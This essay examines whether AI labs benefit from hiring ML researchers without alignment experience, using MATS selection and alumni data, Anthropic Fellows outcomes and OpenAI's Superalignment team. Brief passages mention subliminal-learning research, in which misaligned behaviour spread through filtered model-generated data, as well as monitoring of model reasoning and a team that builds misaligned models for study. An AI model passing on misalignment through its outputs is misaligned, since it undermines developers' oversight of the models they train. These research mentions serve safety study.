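Both figures are right because success was rare. Of 2,203 MATS applicants, mentors ranked 189 (8.6%), and 126 received offers. The five groups' success rates typically differ from that 8.6% average by about 4 percentage points. Individual results, which can only be 0% or 100%, have a standard deviation of about 28 points. Dividing 4 by 28 gives 0.14, and squaring that gives 2%. Applicants in the highest fifth were four times as likely to succeed as those in the lowest, but 85% of the highest fifth still failed, so the score predicts any one person's result poorly.

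Past involvement in AI safety predicted even less. MATS counted how many kinds of involvement each applicant reported, such as courses and research programs, and the applicants whom mentors ranked had the higher count in only about 53% of comparisons. Years of involvement did a little better, at 60%. Adding the count to the main formula did not improve its predictions. These measures are crude, since one serious research program can produce the same count as three superficial ones. They provide decent evidence that simply being around the field longer does not impress mentors, but little about people who have published good alignment research.

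A referee from an AI safety organisation made much more difference. In *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, MATS found that mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had such a referee and 7.2% of those who did not. Excluding the 412 people in the second group with no classified referee, many of whom had dropped out early, raises its rate only to about 9%. The rate for applicants with a referee from the AI industry was 10.2%. These results fit what employers told MATS in 2025 about trusted recommendations. The referee may have persuaded mentors, or may just be a sign that the applicant had already done good work in the field.

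Some people are accepted without any of this. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a mathematics and computer science graduate with no ML or AI safety experience on their resume describes winning a place with OpenAI's safety team for autumn 2026. They had three research papers in other subjects and a software internship, and suspected that a detailed research proposal had earned them the interview. They applied to nine groups of mentors, and eight turned them down.

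### Being chosen and doing well

Mentors' choices at MATS are a reasonable guide to what some lab researchers look for, since MATS listed Anthropic's Alignment Science team among its summer 2026 mentors. They are a much poorer guide to who does good research. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS compared applications from three earlier cohorts with the ratings mentors gave during the program. Together, all the measures taken at application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in those ratings, in groups of 55 to 67 fellows.

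The difference is clearest for a timed coding test, which predicted admission fairly well in three cohorts but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings. MATS's analysis recommends giving the test less weight. However, the low correlation is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because fellows who got in despite a poor coding score presumably had some other strength, which would hide any benefit of coding skill among the people admitted. The same problem affects a work test that Anthropic designed. The formula's score had essentially no correlation with performance on it, but only 87 people took part, and nearly all of them already had high scores.

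Having a referee from an AI safety organisation also predicted performance less well than it predicted selection. Among 86 fellows in the cohort before summer 2026, MATS found that those with such a referee averaged 7.65 out of 10 in mentors' ratings, against 7.31 for the rest. Once reviewers' own scores were taken into account, having such a referee did not help predict the ratings. These references are therefore weak evidence for a lab choosing between two strong candidates.

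Even the ratings are an imperfect measure of research. They average marks for domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and commitment to the mission, so fellows with alignment experience may score higher partly because of what they already knew. The four marks were also correlated, which suggests that mentors based all four on one overall impression of each fellow.

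## What became of people who switched

Anthropic's Fellows program is the largest source of evidence on what people achieve after entering safety work by a route that doesn't require alignment experience. Over 80% of the first cohort produced papers, and Anthropic said over 40% joined the company full-time to work on safety. In late 2026, after more than 200 people had taken part, Anthropic reported that over 65% of fellows had published work from their fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts had joined the company to work on safety. The hiring figures leave out fellows who took safety jobs elsewhere, so the total share who went into safety jobs is higher.

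The apparent decline may mean very little. Anthropic had planned a first cohort of 10 to 15 people, so "over 40%" was probably five to seven hires. The later percentages cover far more people, some of whom may have finished too recently to publish anything or start a job. Anthropic's wording has also varied. It said in its listing for the 2026 cohorts that over 40% of earlier fellows had "received a full-time offer", which could include offers they turned down. If the 35% applies to roughly 200 people, Anthropic has hired about 70 of them, which would make the fellowship a major route into its safety work.

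One of the program's best-known results is subliminal learning. Researchers had a model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers unrelated to owls. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in the same way, even through rigorously filtered data, but only when both models had started from the same base model. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so removing visibly bad examples from that output may not make it safe.

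Anthropic credits the work to a group led by two fellows, Alex Cloud and Minh Le, with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans. Cloud already had experience in the field, so this result is poor evidence of what a newcomer can do. He had led a 2024 paper on confining what a neural network learns to chosen parts of it. Another pair of fellows, Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, worked on agents that found $4.6 million worth of exploitable flaws in blockchain contracts. That project presumably needed a lot of security and programming skill but hardly any alignment knowledge.

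Anthropic does not give separate percentages for fellows with and without alignment experience, so the overall figures don't show whether the experienced ones did much better. There is also no comparison group, and people who can win a place against heavy competition might have found safety jobs anyway.

Anthropic's researchers pitch project ideas, and the fellows pick one and shape it with their mentor, so people who already have alignment experience do much of the work of choosing the problem. The publication rate shows that fellows can carry out a project with this help, which is roughly what the skill-transfer view predicts for running experiments. It shows little about whether they could have chosen a good project alone.

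### MATS alumni

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs, which ran from the winter of 2021 to the summer of 2023. Of the 72 who replied, 78% were working on alignment (49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers), and 1.4% were working on making AI more capable.

The response rate was 46%, so MATS must have surveyed about 157 people. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the people who didn't respond were, to about 90%, if all of them were. It is probably nearer the middle of that range, since people whose careers have gone well are more likely to respond. The 49% also doesn't show how many people joined lab safety teams, because it includes those at nonprofits and other employers.

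Most of these alumni were early in their careers. Only 20% had a PhD, and 40% had no degree above a bachelor's. A strong ML researcher would start with a better record, so the survey may understate their chances of getting a job.

Among the program's alumni, 72% said mentorship was either the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. One wrote that the greatest benefit came from "rapidly internalizing the world-models of experienced alignment researchers". Another described absorbing knowledge of the field from seminars, other participants and conversations at parties. These alumni seem to have learned much of what they know about alignment from colleagues. That is a reason for a lab to care less about each new hire's experience and more about how many experienced people the hire will work with.

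MATS ran another survey in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. *Where do MATS alumni go?* (2026), part of the same draft set of analyses as the selection data, covers 106 of them. Combining its cohort figures gives about 64% who had published something since the program. The rate was 33% in the latest cohort, which had had the least time to publish. MATS warns that respondents were self-selected and heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

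The employment figures can't show how many people the labs hired. In the latest cohort, 94% of respondents are listed as being at an AI safety organisation and 100% as being at a frontier lab, so nearly everyone must be counted in both categories.

When asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. In its commentary, MATS ranks connections and credentials above skills, but this is true only if the last three answers are added together. Either way, part of the benefit was that employers could more easily recognise people's ability, and an ML researcher with a strong publication record needs less help with that.

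When MATS was recruiting for summer 2026, it had trained 446 fellows and said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. The 80% figure comes from an advertisement for the program, but it is close to the earlier survey result.

### The grants to newcomers

OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants could have been a better test of how newcomers do without close supervision. Winners chose their own projects, while Anthropic's fellows choose from their mentors' ideas. OpenAI told applicants that winners would get a shared Slack workspace with its researchers and that it planned to arrange office hours. It asked for a brief quarterly email and public results at the end.

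OpenAI does not appear to have published how many winners were new to alignment or what they produced as a group, so the evidence is scattered acknowledgements in papers. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024), whose authors include Hunter Lang and David Sontag, is one of the more informative cases. It analyses mathematically when a strong model can correct the mistakes of the weaker model that labelled its training data. Two years earlier, Lang and Sontag had worked on using language models to extract information from clinical text.

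Their paper appeared in May 2024, about three months after grant applications closed and five months after OpenAI published the experiments that the paper builds on. Researchers from outside alignment could move that quickly because learning from unreliable labels was already an established subject in ML. The grant was only part of their funding, and they may have started before it arrived. Their speed supports the skill-transfer view for problems that someone else has already formulated as ML problems.

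Other acknowledgements are less informative. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), for example, acknowledges a Superalignment grant to one of its many contributors, but that doesn't show that the person was new to alignment or that the grant changed what they worked on.

### The Superalignment team

OpenAI's team published its main result in December 2023, five months after its call for ML researchers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the experiment in which a small model supervises a larger one, and the score that Wen and colleagues later used. The team ran the experiment on 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and the task of predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer.

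When they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on the language tasks. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for confident predictions, even where it disagreed with the weaker model, raised the figure to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies train chatbots, and no method worked consistently across all settings.

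Ten of the twelve authors were primary authors, and six of those ten have a usable public record of what they did before. Burns, Izmailov and Baker list their work on personal websites, and Yining Chen does so in a CV. Jan Hendrik Kirchner named his field in a profile on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post, and Leopold Aschenbrenner has a Wikipedia article.

| Author | Earlier field | Earlier work on alignment |
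|---|---|---|
| Burns | ML benchmarks and language models | Yes, a method for finding what a model knows without using labels |
| Izmailov | Bayesian deep learning, distillation, robustness | None listed |
| Kirchner | Computational neuroscience | Yes, a 2022 analysis of the alignment literature |
| Baker | Reinforcement learning and robotics at OpenAI | One related paper, on checking a model's reasoning step by step |
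| Chen | Theory of self-training and of adapting models to new data | None listed |
| Aschenbrenner | Economics | Essays about the field, but no research |

Of the remaining four, Jeff Wu had already worked on training language models with human feedback. Izmailov and Chen fit OpenAI's description of the ideal recruit very well, but they worked alongside people with alignment experience and under Leike, who had been publishing on the subject since at least 2018.

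Izmailov and Chen also brought knowledge more specific than general ML skill. Distillation trains one model on another's outputs, and self-training trains a model on model-generated labels. Both are closely related to weak-to-strong supervision. Burns and colleagues point out these connections, and their confidence term resembles a technique from 2004. The question they worked on came from alignment researchers, who had been discussing for years how people could supervise systems that knew more than they did.

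The authors also saw reasons to doubt their own experiment. GPT-4 had learned from a lot of text by people who could already do the tasks, which may have made its abilities unusually easy to draw out. A superhuman model's abilities might be harder to draw out because no person has ever demonstrated them. The team as a whole showed the sort of judgement that critics worry newcomers will lack.

The paper is still an imperfect test of OpenAI's hiring call, because some of its authors joined the company before the call. Baker had been at OpenAI for years, and Kirchner was there by 2022. The people who answered the call had less than a year to show what they could do.

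OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike left. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He criticized the company's priorities and did not blame the people he had hired. OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner that April over an alleged leak, which he disputes.

The team's end doesn't show that hiring people without alignment experience was a mistake. Leike, one of the two leaders whose departure ended it, was among the most experienced alignment researchers at the company. OpenAI later closed two more teams, AGI Readiness in October 2024 and Mission Alignment in February 2026, so the closures seem to have more to do with the company than with one recruiting rule.

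Research on the same problems continued. Leike took up weak-to-strong supervision, scalable oversight and the automation of alignment research again at Anthropic, as The Verge reported in *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic*. In July 2024, OpenAI researchers released *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, a paper on models that help people find mistakes in code, and thanked Leike and Sutskever for "their vision of superalignment".

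Baker, Burns and Izmailov took different paths after co-writing the weak-to-strong paper. *Bowen Baker* lists Baker's later papers, which are largely about monitoring AI models' reasoning for misbehaviour, so his switch from reinforcement learning seems to have lasted. Burns became a mentor in Anthropic's Fellows program. In *Keynote 6*, Izmailov (2025) described moving on to work on reasoning models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, before becoming a professor at New York University. He still listed alignment among his interests. Other ML teams will also want the strong ML researchers that a lab hires for safety work.

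### Individual careers

Lab safety teams employ people who came straight from ML. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* describes Dylan Sam, who earned a PhD in Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department and now works at OpenAI on safer training data and on monitoring models for harmful behaviour. Gabriel Wu, an alignment researcher there, had run a student AI safety group at Harvard. The biographies don't show how much alignment research either had done before being hired, and an ML PhD can include plenty of it.

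Kirchner's move from neuroscience was longer. He discussed his application to OpenAI and his work on its alignment team in *Neuroscience, AI & OpenAI*, a Max Planck PhDnet podcast for doctoral researchers. He had published on the alignment literature before he joined, so his case is better evidence that an outsider can gain experience independently than that a lab will hire people without it. Steven Byrnes moved into safety research without joining an AI lab. He worked as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory, until 2021 and has done safety research full-time since, first on grants and now at Astera.

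Scott Aaronson's case is the most disputed. Aaronson is a complexity theorist, who studies which problems computers can solve efficiently, and he spent two years at OpenAI from 2022. In a lecture that November he described his main project as a statistical watermark for text. A language model normally picks each next word partly at random. Under Aaronson's scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine the pick, in a way that looks random to a reader. Anyone with the key can test whether a passage contains too many of the favoured words to be a coincidence. Kirchner built a working prototype, but OpenAI had not released the tool when Aaronson left.

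A commenter on Wentworth's post about the streetlight effect argued that none of this had really helped AI safety. The commenter thought Aaronson had done what Wentworth complains of, using familiar techniques on a problem that suited them. The commenter admitted that this was a single case, though one of the most promising.

The criticism is partly fair. A watermark could help people catch fraud or cheating, but it does nothing to make a more capable system pursue what people intend. Still, Aaronson's watermark solved a real problem, and OpenAI's decision not to release it doesn't mean his research failed. He is also not a close match for a strong ML researcher, because complexity theorists mostly prove theorems and most lab safety work is experimental. His case mainly suggests that brilliant newcomers drift towards problems that fit their existing tools unless somebody directs them elsewhere.

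The same commenter had tried recruiting for raw ability in France. They approached medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad and students at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and organised an event on corrigibility, the problem of building AI systems that let people correct them. The commenter wrote that the people who succeeded in the long run were not the top students but those who were motivated, reasoned carefully and shared their work online. These people had also read the Sequences, Yudkowsky's series of essays on reasoning, and had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible.

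This is one recruiter's recollection, and it doesn't include how many people tried or how many lasted. People who already belonged to the community may also have found it easier to get funding and jobs there. Someone who had worked on similar recruiting replied that most of the people they found were indeed the motivated ones, but that recruiting them could still be a mistake if it only added more people like those already in the field. If the recollection is right, it supports selecting for risk motivation and alignment knowledge over talent alone. It doesn't support requiring alignment experience, since the people who succeeded were students who mostly can't have had much.

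Some people MATS surveyed in 2024 described switches that went badly or stalled. One had spent years applying for any safety job that fitted their constraints, had found short-term grants too stressful and was starting to doubt that they could make a difference. Another had left a job as an ML engineer and thought they might have become a better engineer by staying, because the technical problems there were harder. A third came away feeling they had no place in the AI safety community. A fourth, by contrast, was about to pause a PhD to join an Anthropic team that deliberately builds misaligned models to study them. People disappointed by a program are less likely to answer its survey, so there are probably more of them than these replies suggest.
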